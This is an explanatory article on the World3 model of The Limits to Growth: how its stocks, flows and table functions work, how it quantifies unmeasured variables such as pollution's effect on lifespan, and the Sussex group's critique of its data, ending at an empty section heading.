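# The dispute over unmeasured variables in the World3 model of The Limits to Growth

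## What World3 is and how it calculates

World3 is a computer model of the world's population, industry, farming, resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built it in the early 1970s for the Club of Rome, an informal group of about seventy industrialists, officials and academics who believed that existing institutions could no longer cope with the world's problems. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) presented the results to general readers. It concluded that if existing trends continued, growth would end within a hundred years, most probably in a "rather sudden and uncontrollable decline in both population and industrial capacity".

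The Limits to Growth sold ten million copies and began an argument that is still going on, much of it about the numbers in its model, World3. To run the model, the team had to estimate how much a given amount of pollution shortens the average life, which nobody had measured. Many other relationships in the model also lacked measurements. Critics thought that such guesses left the conclusions without support, while the modelers thought that the general shape of the outcome hardly depended on them.

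### World2 and World3

The method behind both models came from Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who had worked on automatic control and early digital computers before moving to the university's management school in 1956. According to the System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics*, it began with a problem at General Electric, whose appliance plants in Kentucky went through a three-year cycle of hiring and layoffs. Forrester worked through the company's decision rules by hand and found that they produced the cycle even without changes in the wider economy. He developed this into system dynamics, a way of simulating a system as quantities that build up and drain away and affect one another through feedback loops.

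According to Hecox (1976), in *Limits to Growth Revisited*, Forrester first addressed the Club of Rome on 29 June 1970, at a meeting in Bern. He sketched a world model on the flight home. In July the Club's members spent ten days at MIT examining it, and their executive committee then set up a one-year research program with $250,000 from the Volkswagen Foundation. Forrester was busy with his work on cities, so he suggested a former student, Dennis Meadows, to direct the program. Meadows's team of seventeen started that autumn and finished in eighteen months.

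Two models came out of this, and readers have confused them ever since. World2 is Forrester's refinement of the sketch, published in *World Dynamics* (1971). It has only five state variables, which OpenModelica's *Forrester's World Model* lists as population, pollution, natural resources, capital, and the share of capital in agriculture. The Meadows team built World3 by taking World2 as a prototype and dividing it into more detailed sectors. For example, they split World2's single population into four age groups.

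Forrester printed all of World2 in his book. *The Limits to Growth* described World3 and its results but left out the equations, which the team published in a technical report two years later. In the meantime World2 was easier to criticize, and some of the best-known criticism, including that of the economist William Nordhaus, is about World2.

The Meadows team said they wanted World3 to show behavior modes, meaning the general shape of a path over time: steady growth, a smooth levelling off, oscillation, or overshoot followed by collapse. They compared this to throwing a ball in the air. Anyone can predict that the ball will rise, slow down and fall, but predicting how high it will go or where it will land takes exact information about the throw and the wind. They claimed only the general kind of knowledge about the world, and they did not offer the model as a forecast of, say, population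 in a particular year.

### Stocks, flows and feedback loops

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the number of people alive. A flow is the rate at which something fills or drains it, such as births or deaths per year. The computer moves each stock forward in small steps of time with one piece of bookkeeping:

new stock = old stock + length of step × (inflow − outflow)

Take a town of 10,000 people in which 5 percent of the population die each year and births equal 7 percent. With a step of one year, the first update is

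10,000 + 1 × (700 − 500) = 10,200.

In the second year there are 714 births and 510 deaths, because both depend on the new total, and the population reaches 10,404. A shorter step gives a slightly different answer because births and deaths are recalculated sooner. With two half-year steps, the town's population reaches 10,100 and then 10,201 by the end of the first year.

This small example contains two feedback loops. More people have more babies, which makes more people. This is a positive, or reinforcing, loop, and left alone it produces exponential growth. More people also means more deaths, which leaves fewer people. This is a negative, or balancing, loop. With a birth rate of 7 percent and a death rate of 5 percent, the town grows. If the death rate rises to 9 percent, the town shrinks, although the loops themselves are the same.

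World3 works the same way on a larger scale. *Numerical Optimization in System Dynamics Models* (Costa-Alves, Gourdain and Gallard, 2026) describes it as two reinforcing loops, one for population and one for capital, limited by five balancing processes: mortality, depreciation, land erosion, pollution damage and resource depletion. The stocks fall into five sectors in the equations listed by the software project WorldDynamics.

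| Sector | Stocks | What changes them |
|---|---|---|
| Population | People aged 0–14, 15–44, 45–64, and 65 or over | Births, deaths, and ageing into the next group |
| Capital | Industrial capital; service capital | Investment and depreciation |
| Agriculture | Arable land; potentially arable land; urban and industrial land; land fertility | Clearing, erosion and building; loss and recovery of fertility |
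| Nonrenewable resources | One combined stock | Use only, since nothing refills it |
| Pollution | One stock of long-lived pollutants | Emissions, after a delay, and natural breakdown |

The sectors are very coarse. The model has no countries, and every figure is a world average. It combines oil, iron and diamonds into a single resource, and lead, mercury and stable pesticides into a single pollutant. No natural unit covers such mixtures, so the model expresses them relative to 1970. A pollution level of 10 means ten times the 1970 level.

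### Auxiliary equations and table functions

The science writer Brian Hayes translated all of World3 line by line into a program that runs in a web browser, and described the work in *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012). The model has about 150 equations, of which 12 update stocks and 21 set flows. Nearly all the others are auxiliary equations, which calculate the intermediate quantities that the flows depend on, such as food per person, life expectancy and desired family size. The model also contains more than 400 constants, coefficients, table entries and starting values.

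Hayes's most useful observation is about where the freedom in the model lies. Conservation laws discipline the stocks and flows. A population can change only through births and deaths, and the accounts have to balance. Auxiliary equations carry information and not material, so no such law applies to them, and a modeler can give them almost any mathematical form. They also run in long chains. Services include health care, health care lengthens life, and longer lives mean fewer deaths, which is simple enough to state, but Hayes needed about a dozen steps to trace the path from service capital to population. (Conservation is a weaker discipline than it sounds for resources and pollution, where the accounts balance in units that the modelers invented.)

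Many auxiliary equations are table functions. Instead of a formula, the modeler writes down a short list of points, and the computer draws straight lines between them. The best-known example is the "lifetime multiplier from pollution", the factor by which pollution scales life expectancy up or down. WorldDynamics lists eleven points for it, one at every tenth unit of pollution from 0 to 100. Seven of them are enough to show the shape:

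| Pollution (1970 = 1) | 0 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Suppose that pollution stands at 25 times its 1970 level. That lies halfway between the entries for 20 and 30, so the multiplier lies halfway between 0.97 and 0.95:

0.97 + (25 − 20)/(30 − 20) × (0.95 − 0.97) = 0.96.

Life expectancy is then 4 percent lower than it would be without pollution. At 85 times the 1970 level, the same procedure gives 0.475, so pollution cuts life expectancy by more than half.

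World3 then calculates life expectancy as a fixed base value times four multipliers, for food, health services, pollution and crowding. If food per person is twice the subsistence level, the food multiplier is 1.2. If health services come to 40 dollars per person, their multiplier is 1.6 in the table for later years. With pollution at 0.96 and crowding at a neutral 1, life expectancy is 1.2 × 1.6 × 0.96 × 1, or about 1.84 times the base. Four more tables convert life expectancy into death rates, one for each age group. At a life expectancy of 50 years, the rate for children under 15 is 0.0155, or 15.5 deaths a year per thousand children. These deaths are a flow out of the stock of children, so a number that someone chose for a curve eventually enters an equation governed by conservation.

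Hayes points out in American Scientist that the team could have added the four factors instead of multiplying them, and that the two methods give very different results at the extremes. A factor of zero adds nothing to a sum, but it reduces a product, and therefore life expectancy, to zero. In World3 the health multiplier never falls below 1, so a total loss of health services cannot reduce life expectancy to zero, but the food multiplier does start at zero. A further rule keeps life expectancy between 20 and 80 years whatever the product is.

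Finally, World3 includes delays. In a simple delay, the delayed figure closes a fixed share of its gap with the actual figure each year. If industrial output per person doubles from 200 to 400 dollars and the delay constant is 20 years, the delayed figure rises by 200/20 = 10 dollars in the first year, 9.50 in the second, and by smaller amounts after that. World3 places three such delays in series between income and the number of children people want, because the team assumed that families take a generation or two to adjust to greater wealth. A system with many such delays can go well past a limit before any part of it responds.

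### The standard run

The team called the simulation with default values the standard run, and later writers often call it business as usual. It assumes no great change in human values or in the way the world economy had worked since 1900. Population rises from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 3.5 billion in 1970, and industrial output, food and services per person all grow. In 1970 about 95 percent of the original resources are still in the ground. Some decades later industry collapses, and then population does too.

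One table explains most of what happens. As resources run down, a growing share of industrial capital has to go into extracting them:

| Resources remaining | 60% or more | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of capital used to obtain them | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 70% | 90% |

Only the capital left over produces industrial output. When the remaining resources fall from 60 to 30 percent, the productive share of capital drops from 95 to 50 percent, and output from the same factories falls by almost half. Depreciation does not fall with it, because machines wear out in proportion to how many there are. Eventually investment no longer replaces what wears out, and the capital stock shrinks. Farming and services also decline, since by then they rely on industry for fertilizer, fuel and hospital equipment. Population keeps rising for a while, partly because so many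 people are young and family size adjusts slowly, until shortages of food and health care push up the death rate.

In the standard run, resources run out around the middle of the twenty-first century. Meadows and colleagues did not claim that this date was accurate, and they deliberately left the vertical scales off their graphs. But they asserted with some confidence that growth would stop before 2100 without a major change in the system.

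The team may have set the resource stock too low. They had assumed enough for 250 years at 1970 rates of use, and they ran the model again with twice as much. Doubling the stock adds relatively little time if use keeps growing. At 4 percent growth a year, for example, a 250-year supply lasts about 60 years and a 500-year supply about 76. In the second run, industry therefore grows for somewhat longer, until pollution stops it.

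Here too the collapse reinforces itself, because nature breaks pollution down more slowly as it accumulates. At about 100 times the 1970 level, pollution's half-life is five times as long as it was at the 1970 level. Pollution harms food production well before it does much direct harm to health. At 20 times the 1970 level, it directly lowers life expectancy by only 3 percent, but farmland loses 30 percent of its fertility a year, not counting any recovery. Pollution and hunger together raise the death rate. The behavior mode is still overshoot and collapse, but the cause is different.

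### Main publications in the dispute

- **1971:** Jay Forrester, *World Dynamics*, with the full listing of World2.
- **1972:** Meadows and colleagues, *The Limits to Growth*, launched in Washington on 2 March.
- **1973:** *Models of Doom*, by a group at the University of Sussex, printed together with a response from the Meadows team.
- **1973:** William Nordhaus, "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data", in *The Economic Journal*.
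- **1974:** Dennis Meadows and colleagues, *Dynamics of Growth in a Finite World*, the technical report with the equations of World3.
- **1976:** Wil Thissen, "Investigations into the World3 Model", on its capital and resource sectors.
- **1992:** Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and Jørgen Randers, *Beyond the Limits*, with a revised model, World3-91.
- **2004:** The same three, *Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update*, with a further revision.
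- **2008:** Graham Turner's comparison of the 1972 scenarios with thirty years of data.
- **2020:** Gaya Herrington's update of that comparison.

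## How World3 puts numbers on unmeasured things

A soft variable is one that modelers think is causally important but that has no agreed unit or data series. World3 has many of them. The argument about them has been muddled from the start because people say "there are no data" about very different situations.

### Four kinds of missing measurement

Some quantities have no unit at all. The usual example comes from World2, where Forrester plotted "quality of life" beside the model's stocks. Wolfram's *Scenario_3*, a software version of one of his runs, still draws the same curve. Forrester calculated it from material living standards, food, crowding and pollution. No statistical office could have supplied the figures, because someone first has to decide what quality of life consists of and how much each part counts. In World2 this does surprisingly little damage. No other equation uses the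 result, so a reader who thinks the index worthless can delete it, and population, capital and pollution will follow exactly the same paths. (Strictly speaking, it lacks a unit without being a soft variable, since nothing in the model depends on it.)

Things without a unit affect World3's results. The team never defined crowding, for example, but used two tables in its place. One gives the urban share of the population based on world population, and the other gives the harm done by city life based on industrial output per person.

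The modelers treated social norms about family size in a similar way. World3 starts from a figure of four children and scales it by two tables, both of which WorldDynamics lists. The first table sets the norm, which falls from five children at zero industrial output per person to three at 800 dollars a year. The second represents how families respond to the norm when times are better or worse than they expected. It runs from 0.5, when output per person is 20 percent below its recent average, to 1, when it is 20 percent above. At 400 dollars the norm is 3.6 children. If output is at its recent average, the second factor is 0.7 and couples want 2.5 children. If output falls 20 percent below the average, they want 1.8. This recession drop of 0.7 children rests on the five numbers in the second table.

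Adding up unlike things raises a different problem, which better measurement does not solve. Suppose that a country's soil contains 100 tonnes of lead and 10 tonnes of a pesticide, and that the lead then doubles while the pesticide stays the same. By weight, pollution has risen from 110 to 210 tonnes, or 1.9 times. But if a tonne of the pesticide does as much harm as 50 tonnes of lead, pollution has risen from 600 to 700 tonnes in lead equivalents, or 1.2 times. Even with perfect measurements, the result depends on how the materials are weighted. World3's persistent pollution depends on such weights, because the team gave industrial and agricultural materials separate toxicity indices. Resource units have the same problem, since somebody has to decide how much iron is equivalent to a barrel of oil.

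Other quantities have clear units but poor data. Health services can be measured in dollars per person, researchers can survey people about how many children they want, and the share of industrial output that people consume can be calculated from accounts. In 1970, nobody had a reliable world average for any of these going back to 1900. The team set consumption at 43 percent. An error in that figure also changes industrial investment, because World3 calculates investment as whatever remains after other uses. When food and services are both at their desired levels, farming and services take 10 percent each, which leaves 37 percent to invest. If people really consumed 47.3 percent, a tenth more than the team thought, investment would drop by almost an eighth, to 32.7 percent.

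Finally, it may be possible to measure two quantities without knowing how one affects the other. Health spending and life expectancy both have units, and records of both exist for many countries. But countries that spend more on health also tend to have more food and cleaner water, so comparing countries does not show how many years of life the spending added. The effect also depends on what the money buys. Hayes suggested in American Scientist that vaccinating the young and running nursing homes for the old might well affect the population differently, whereas World3 uses a single curve for all health spending. The effect of pollution on lifespan poses the same problem, with the added complication that pollution is an aggregate.

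Collecting more data fixes only the shortage of data. Crowding must first be defined, and measuring pollution as a single quantity requires deciding how much weight to give each pollutant. To learn how pollution affects people, researchers would need experiments, or populations that differ in pollution but little else.

### Life expectancy step by step

The life expectancy equation brings most of these difficulties together:

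life expectancy = base value × food × health services × crowding × pollution

Wolfram's *Life_Expectancy*, another reimplementation, gives the base value as 28 years. That is how long people live on average when all four multipliers equal 1, which means subsistence food (230 kilograms per person a year), no health services, no pollution and neutral crowding.

The example is a world with four billion people, a little more than in 1970, and 200 dollars of industrial output per person. The remaining conditions and their table values are as follows.

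| Factor | Condition | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 460 kg per person a year, twice subsistence | 1.20 |
| Health services | 40 dollars per person a year | 1.60 |
| Crowding | Four billion people, 200 dollars of industrial output each | 0.98 |
| Pollution | 25 times the 1970 level | 0.96 |

The result is 28 × 1.20 × 1.60 × 0.98 × 0.96 = 50.6 years.

The health figure of 40 dollars is delayed, with a delay constant of 20 years. In 1940, World3 also switches to a table in which health services have a larger effect on life expectancy, to represent the arrival of cheap modern medicine. The switch raises the life expectancy multiplier for 20 dollars of health services from 1.1 to 1.4.

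The crowding multiplier comes from the two tables described above. Four billion people give an urban share of 0.4, and 200 dollars of output give a harm of 0.05, so the multiplier is 1 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.98. The harm starts at 0.5 for a world without industry, is negative between roughly 270 and 860 dollars, and then becomes positive again. Where it is negative, crowding lengthens life. At 400 dollars, crowding would lengthen the lives of the same four billion people by 4 percent. A curve that changes sign twice needs very good evidence, and crowding is the factor that nobody had defined.

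If pollution rises to 60 times the 1970 level and everything else stays the same, the pollution table's entry for that level is 0.75, and life expectancy falls to 39.5 years.

If the person who drew the curve had written 0.65 instead of 0.75 at 60 times the 1970 pollution level, the curve would fall more steeply after 50 and then run flat to 70. Life expectancy would be 34.2 years, more than five years lower. The death-rate tables would then raise deaths among children under 15 from about 25 to 31 per thousand a year. The change would have no effect at 25 times the 1970 level, because the computer joins neighboring entries with straight lines and a new value at 60 affects only levels between 50 and 70. A run in which pollution never reaches 50 would give exactly the same results.

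The one level people had actually experienced was that of 1970, when the index is 1 by definition. This is a tenth of the way from the table's first entry to its second, so the multiplier is 0.999, which shortens the average life in the example by about 19 days. Population statistics could not have detected such a small effect, so nobody could test the curve against 1970 data, even at its lower end.

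The limits of 20 and 80 years take effect under extreme conditions. Hayes described them as a clamp on life expectancy, but in the 1974 equations they come from the tables for death rates, which begin at a life expectancy of 20 and end at 80. When an input falls outside a table's range, the program returns the value at the nearest end, according to WorldDynamics' *Source code documentation*. At 100 times the 1970 level of pollution, the example gives a life expectancy of 10.5 years, but people die at the rates for 20 years. Fertility is still calculated from 10.5 years, because the table that links health to the ability to have children runs down to zero. At 10.5 years, that table gives about half the value that it gives at 20. The upper limit hardly matters, because the best possible food and health services bring the product to 78.4 years, and crowding can add only a little.

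### Multiplying or adding

Multiplying the factors is also a choice for which the team needed evidence. The natural way to add them instead is to sum how far each departs from 1, since four factors close to 1 would themselves sum to about 4. With pollution at 60, the departures are +0.20 for food, +0.60 for health services, −0.02 for crowding and −0.25 for pollution. They sum to 0.53, which gives a life expectancy of 28 × 1.53 = 42.8 years.

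| Pollution (1970 = 1) | Life expectancy, multiplying | Life expectancy, adding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.7 | 49.8 |
| 25 | 50.6 | 48.7 |
| 60 | 39.5 | 42.8 |
| 100 | 10.5 | 27.4 |

Both columns use the same tables. At moderate pollution, the two rules give results that differ by two or three years, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. At the top of the scale, one rule produces a population that is dying out, while the other produces one with roughly the base life expectancy.

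For food, multiplying is clearly better. If people have nothing to eat, multiplying correctly gives a life expectancy of zero, while adding gives about 16 years because it lets health services make up for part of the missing food.

The case for multiplying is much weaker for pollution. Under the additive rule, pollution at 60 times the 1970 level cuts everyone's life expectancy by seven years. Under the multiplicative rule, it cuts life expectancy by a quarter, which is seven years for a population with subsistence food and no doctors, 13 years in the example, and nearly 20 for a population with the best food and health care in the tables. Multiplying therefore implies that pollution takes more years of life from rich populations than from poor ones. This may be true, if only because long-lived people have more years to lose. But it is also quite possible that good hospitals treat much of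 the damage and badly fed people suffer most, in which case poor populations would lose more years.

Better evidence about each curve separately would not settle the choice between the two rules, because they give the same answer when the other three factors equal 1 (21 years at a pollution level of 60). To tell them apart, a researcher would need to see heavy pollution in combination with good and bad food, and with good and bad medicine. Hayes brought up the choice to show how many such decisions are buried in the model, and he did not think either rule was correct. This decision is hard to find because it appears in the listing only as a row of multiplication signs.

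### Why the team included guesses

In *Groping in the dark* (Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann, 1982), a book about a conference at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, Donella Meadows explained why the World3 team included variables that nobody had measured. She had worked on the model's population sector and was the main writer of *The Limits to Growth*. The conference organizers had sent a questionnaire to the makers of seven global models, and Meadows answered for the Forrester and Meadows models. Her answers also represented the views of Dennis Meadows, but Forrester did not review them.

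Her main reason was that leaving something out amounts to saying that it does not matter, which is often the one thing modelers know to be false. In World3's equation, dropping pollution means setting the pollution multiplier to 1 at every level of pollution, and nobody had evidence for that value either.

She added that "even an approximation will yield better results than total exclusion", but this is not always true. Leaving a factor out is the same as setting its multiplier to 1, so a guess helps only if it is closer to the true value than 1 is. The table's value of 0.75 at a pollution level of 60 is better than leaving pollution out if the true multiplier is below 0.875, halfway between the two. If the true multiplier is 0.95, life expectancy in the example should be 50.1 years. A model without pollution gives 52.7 and is wrong by less than three years, while World3 gives 39.5 and is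 wrong by more than ten. To justify a particular curve for a factor, the modeler therefore has to know roughly how much it matters, not just that it does.

Meadows gave three further reasons. The team wanted only the general tendencies of the system, and she thought a correct feedback loop with somewhat inaccurate numbers was often good enough for that. A written number is also a hypothesis that others can attack, and it may prompt someone to measure the quantity. Finally, once a guess is in the model, the modelers can vary it to find out whether better knowledge would be worth having. The last two reasons avoid the difficulty above because a guess doesn't have to be accurate to be tested.

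### The evidence behind the curves

*The Limits to Growth* came out without its equations, so for two years critics could not find the model's guesses to challenge them. Meadows wrote that documentation should be clear, easy to get and prompt, and that no global model had met all three conditions, "including our own". She called the situation a disgrace.

The 1974 technical report, *Dynamics of Growth in a Finite World*, documents the model thoroughly. It prints the full program on pages 567 to 584. Its discussion of life expectancy begins on page 61, followed by the curves for food (page 66), health services (page 76), crowding (page 90) and pollution (page 94). The model in the report differs slightly from the one in the book, in both numbers and structure, as *The World3 model revisited in Python* notes in presenting PyWorld3, an open-source version. Outsiders have been able to rebuild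 the 1974 model from the printed report. In *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model*, Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros (2019) rewrote it in another programming language and got close to the published standard run. They attributed most of the remaining error to the poor quality of the old printed graphs.

Opinions differ on how well the team used evidence. Hayes accused them of a casual attitude to gathering data and of "outright hostility to statistical methods". Heath and colleagues wrote that the parameters came from a large amount of published data, though they also found that some of the data were sparse or missing. Meadows's account partly supports both views. The team used comparisons between countries, time series, anecdotes and direct observation of people making decisions, but they made little use of formal statistics and usually fitted their curves by eye. She argued that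 global models simulate conditions so unlike any on record that a regression on past data means little there. That is a fair objection to regression, but it also applies to curves drawn by hand, since there are no data for those conditions.

The curves vary a great deal in how much evidence could stand behind them:

- **Demand for services.** This curve gives the services per person that a society wants at each level of industrial output per person, in nine entries. Heath and colleagues plotted the real-world observations behind it, and the model's line runs through a scatter of points. Here the team was doing ordinary curve fitting.
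- **Food and lifespan.** Two of the six entries need no data. Without food, life expectancy is zero, and at subsistence the multiplier is 1 by definition. The other four, from 1.2 to 1.4, cover two to five times subsistence, and since countries differ in both diet and lifespan, the team could compare them.
- **Health services and lifespan.** The two tables have six entries each, and the first in each is 1 by definition. Countries differ here too, but their wealth, food and health spending rise together, so ten entries depend on untangling them.
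- **Pollution and lifespan.** The first of eleven entries is 1 by definition. The other ten start at ten times the 1970 level, which the world as a whole had never reached, so the number of world observations behind them is zero. Local poisonings could suggest that the curve slopes downward, but they could not say what a world average of 60 would do.

Heath and colleagues sorted the model's inputs by whether each rested on intuition or a single source, on two or three sources, or on more, and gave the poorly supported ones wider margins of error. They admitted that these margins were essentially arbitrary where data were lacking. A standard deviation measures how far observations scatter around their average, so it cannot be estimated from a single observation.

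In 1982, when asked which parts of the model she trusted, Meadows expressed great confidence in its basic qualitative conclusions and fairly great confidence in most of its feedback loops. Her confidence in the parameters was mixed. Some were well-known physical or biological constants, some were social statistics that were quite likely to change, and the rest were "pure guesses that are perhaps only of the right order of magnitude".

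She was describing only one group of parameters, though critics can quote her words as a confession. Even for that group, it is a large admission. If pollution at 60 times the 1970 level shortened life by 2.5 percent, a tenth of the 25 percent given in the table, life expectancy in the example would be 51.4 years instead of 39.5.

She was equally open about the physical limits, calling their values "fairly uninformed estimates". Besides a 250-year supply of resources, the team assumed 3.2 billion hectares of potential farmland, about twice the area then in use, a maximum yield of three times the 1970 average, and that nature could absorb 25 times as much pollution a year as it did in 1970. Meadows maintained that these limits could be wrong by a factor of ten or more without changing the general conclusions. Inspecting individual curves can't settle that claim because it concerns the behavior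 of the whole model.

Three structural assumptions worried Meadows most, and none involved a soft variable: that each unit of industrial capital yields the same output however much capital there already is, that labor has little effect on output, and that investment gets only what remains of industrial output after other claims. World3 allocates industrial output first to the resource sector, then to consumers, then to farming and services, and last to new industrial capital. Meadows described the consumers' place near the front as "an implicit assumption about the political power of consumers". This assumption has no table or entry of its own, so a critic could check every number in the listing without finding it.

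## The Sussex group's argument that relationships without data are arbitrary

The first critics to work from World3's technical documents belonged to the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex, which studied how science and technology affect the economy and how governments might guide them. The unit's first book was about *The Limits to Growth*.

MacNeil (2025) describes how that book came about in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*. The unit invited Dennis and Donella Meadows to Sussex in July 1972, four months after *The Limits to Growth* appeared. The couple gave the researchers technical reports on the model that the general public had not seen. Dennis Meadows came away thinking that the researchers broadly agreed with *The Limits to Growth*. The researchers felt sure that the couple "would prefer frank and professional criticism to flattery",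 and published a volume of criticism within a year.

The Sussex group's critique has fourteen chapters by thirteen people and covers both World2 and World3. It appeared first in the journal *Futures*, then as a book in Britain, *Thinking about the Future*, and then abroad as *Models of Doom*, with a 24-page response from the Meadows team. In the introduction, Christopher Freeman, the director of the Sussex unit, called the criticism "extensive, and sometimes severe". The group accepted that growth on a finite planet cannot go on forever. They thought the physical limits were less pressing than the Meadows team believed, and that the team did not have the data to show otherwise.

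### From missing data to worthless conclusions

Sam Cole and Ray Curnow put the objection about data most bluntly. They were discussing how pollution, farming and industry affect one another. Since nobody had firm evidence, they wrote, "any relationship assumed in the model must be arbitrary". With the unstated parts filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. A program cannot run without a definite numerical relationship, for example between pollution and harvests.
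2. No firm evidence shows what that relationship is.
3. Whatever numbers the modelers choose are therefore arbitrary.
4. Conclusions that depend on arbitrary numbers carry no weight.

In that sentence, Cole and Curnow claim only that relationships without data are arbitrary. This damages *The Limits to Growth* only if the book's conclusions also lose their weight. Cole and Curnow did not blame the MIT team for the state of the world's statistics, and they hoped the model would encourage someone to collect better ones, but they objected to drawing large conclusions in the meantime.

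MacNeil thinks "arbitrary" was a rhetorical exaggeration, because the Sussex researchers never doubted that pollution, farming and industry affect one another. On this reading, Cole and Curnow meant that the MIT team had not supplied the evidence economists expect when someone specifies a statistical model. This makes the claim more reasonable but weakens the argument, because a number without proper support may still be a better guess than most others.

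### The disputed figures

One dispute was about how much pollution the planet can absorb each year, which World3 put at 25 times the 1970 amount. Pierre-André Julien and Freeman, who had written the Sussex book's chapter on capital, complained in *Malthus in, Malthus out?* (1974) that the World3 team's pollution series covered too few years and only a handful of pollutants. Pauline Marstrand and Craig Sinclair, who wrote the pollution chapter, concluded that this part of World3 advanced "neither our understanding of pollution, nor of its interaction with other aspects" of the world (quoted in Hecox). They worried that a single world pollution figure would distract from local problems that people could still solve.

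Sinclair went further in another chapter, arguing that there were so few reliable data on pollution that any assumption about it had to rely heavily on attitude and judgment. Even when someone could predict a pollutant's future level, its effects were often too uncertain for anyone to recommend a safe level.

Leonard Ross of Columbia University made the same complaint about a different number. In some runs, the MIT team assumed that technology could cut pollution per unit of output by 75 percent at most. Ross told the journalist Willem Oltmans, who interviewed him for *On Growth* (1974), that this ceiling "has no basis in fact" and that existing technology already did better for many kinds of pollution. The ceiling makes a large difference to the model's dates. A 75 percent cut offsets a fourfold rise in output, which takes about 35 years at 4 percent growth, while a 95 percent cut offsets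 a twentyfold rise, which takes about 76 years.

The resource chapter dealt with the 250-year supply of minerals and fuels and the cost of obtaining them. In World3, that cost starts to rise only when less than 60 percent of the resources remain, and about 95 percent remained in 1970. The whole period from 1900 to 1970 therefore lay on the flat part of the cost curve, so records of past costs could not show where the rise would begin or how steep it would be.

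Julien and Freeman disputed that costs would rise. They wrote that empirical studies gave no reason to expect diminishing returns in mining or farming. The MIT team argued that costs rise because miners and farmers turn to worse deposits and soils as the good ones run out. Technical progress had made up for this so far, but the team believed that it was beginning to fall behind. Julien and Freeman replied that nobody knew the long-run trend. Later opinion on the resource figures mostly favored the critics. Four years after *The Limits to Growth*, a retrospective in the magazine Resources, *limits to growth debate*, called the Sussex book "excellent" and the MIT study "seriously wrong in its data on resources".

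World3 assumes that farmland can at most double and yields at most triple from their 1970 levels, so food production can grow at most sixfold. If demand grows by 2 percent a year, it reaches that limit around 2060. The Sussex group argued that once technical change enters the model, the physical limits to farming "recede beyond the time horizon of the model", which ends in 2100. For that to happen with the same doubling of farmland and the same growth in demand, yields would have to reach about 6.6 times the 1970 average. Harvest statistics from 1970 could not show whether the limit on yields was 3 or 6.6 times that average, because no one had yet achieved either worldwide.

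The capital chapter is different, because here the team did have data and the critics thought poorly of them. Among the figures that Julien and Freeman disputed were these:

- **Lifetime of industrial capital: 14 years.** The team took averages from the single year 1967. National figures for depreciation partly reflect tax law, so they are a poor guide to how fast machines wear out.
- **Capital needed for a dollar of yearly industrial output: 3 dollars.** This came from an American study. The economist Simon Kuznets had found values from 2 to 8 in industrialized countries.
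- **Division of investment between industry, services and farming.** The team compared 58 non-communist countries in 1968 and assumed that poorer countries would come to resemble richer ones.

These are ordinary complaints about weak evidence, and a reader can accept all of them without calling the numbers arbitrary.

### How far evidence narrows the choice

The argument is correct that a program needs a number before it can run, but modelers can run it several times with different numbers. The MIT team could have drawn mild, moderate and severe curves for the effect of pollution on lifespan and printed the results of all three.

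The claim that no firm evidence existed is true of some relationships, such as the curve for pollution and lifespan, but not of others, such as the curve for services, which the team had fitted to data.

Evidence can also be indirect. According to Julien and Freeman, Dennis Meadows tried a lifetime of 21 years for industrial capital, and the model showed a collapse in 1970. Since no such collapse had occurred, he concluded that 14 years was probably right. Julien and Freeman objected that he did not investigate further.

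A simplified calculation shows why his test had some force. Suppose industry invests 37 percent of its output and needs 3 dollars of capital to produce 1 dollar of output a year. Investment then adds 12.3 percent (0.37/3) to the capital stock each year. If capital lasts 14 years, about 7.1 percent wears out each year and the stock grows by 5.2 percent. If it lasts 21 years, only 4.8 percent wears out and the stock grows by 7.6 percent. Between 1900 and 1970, capital would multiply about 35 times at the first rate and more than 160 times at the second. A world with that much industry would have used up its resources much sooner.

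A lifetime of 21 years looks wrong only if the other numbers are right. If it took 3.7 dollars of capital to yield a dollar of output, which is well inside Kuznets's range, a 21-year lifetime would also give growth of 5.2 percent. The historical record rules out many pairs of values, but many others fit it equally well. Modelers call such constants unidentifiable.

For the effect of pollution on lifespan there was no historical record to use, but even here some curves are more reasonable than others. Take pollution at 60 times the 1970 level, where World3's multiplier is 0.75. Pollution presumably does not lengthen the average life, and nobody can live for less than no time, so the multiplier must lie between 0 and 1. That rules out very little. Two further pieces of information would narrow it:

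- **The shape of the curve.** Suppose that each additional unit of pollution does at least as much harm as the one before, as in World3's table.
- **One observation.** Suppose that studies of badly polluted regions showed lives 1 percent shorter at ten times the 1970 level.

Harm at a pollution level of 60 must then be at least six times the harm at 10, so the multiplier at 60 is at most 0.94. It is also at least 0.44, because a curve that bends downward cannot pass below the straight line from 0.99 at 10 to zero at 100. In the earlier example, where life expectancy is 52.7 years without pollution, the possible range is now about 23 to 50 years.

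"Arbitrary" is therefore too strong if it means that any curve would do as well as any other. But a range of 23 to 50 years includes both a population collapse and a moderate public health problem. The assumption about shape may also be wrong. Some poisons could do most of their harm at low doses, and then the upper bound would not hold.

Sometimes even the direction of an effect is uncertain. Poorer ores make extraction more expensive and better methods make it cheaper, so a modeler who knows only that resources are finite cannot predict whether the cost of copper will rise or fall over the next thirty years.

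A doubtful number weakens a conclusion only as far as the conclusion depends on it. The direction of the curve is enough to conclude that heavy pollution shortens lives, but concluding that it shortens them by a quarter requires the value itself. Overshoot and collapse falls somewhere between, because the harm has to be large enough and arrive late enough, and only trials with other numbers can show how large and how late. Cole and Curnow ran some trials and found that capital and resources affected the results much more than the other sectors. If so, an arbitrary curve for pollution and health might weaken the conclusions only a little, while an arbitrary resource stock might weaken them a great deal.

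An argument that fails for lack of evidence may still have a true conclusion. Hecox noticed that many critics treated any proven weakness in World3 as proof that growth need not stop. Marie Jahoda, who chaired the Sussex project, saw a danger that people would use her own group's work in the same way. She wrote that the errors of Forrester and Meadows "must not lead to the conclusion that we can sit back and relax".

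### The modelers' replies

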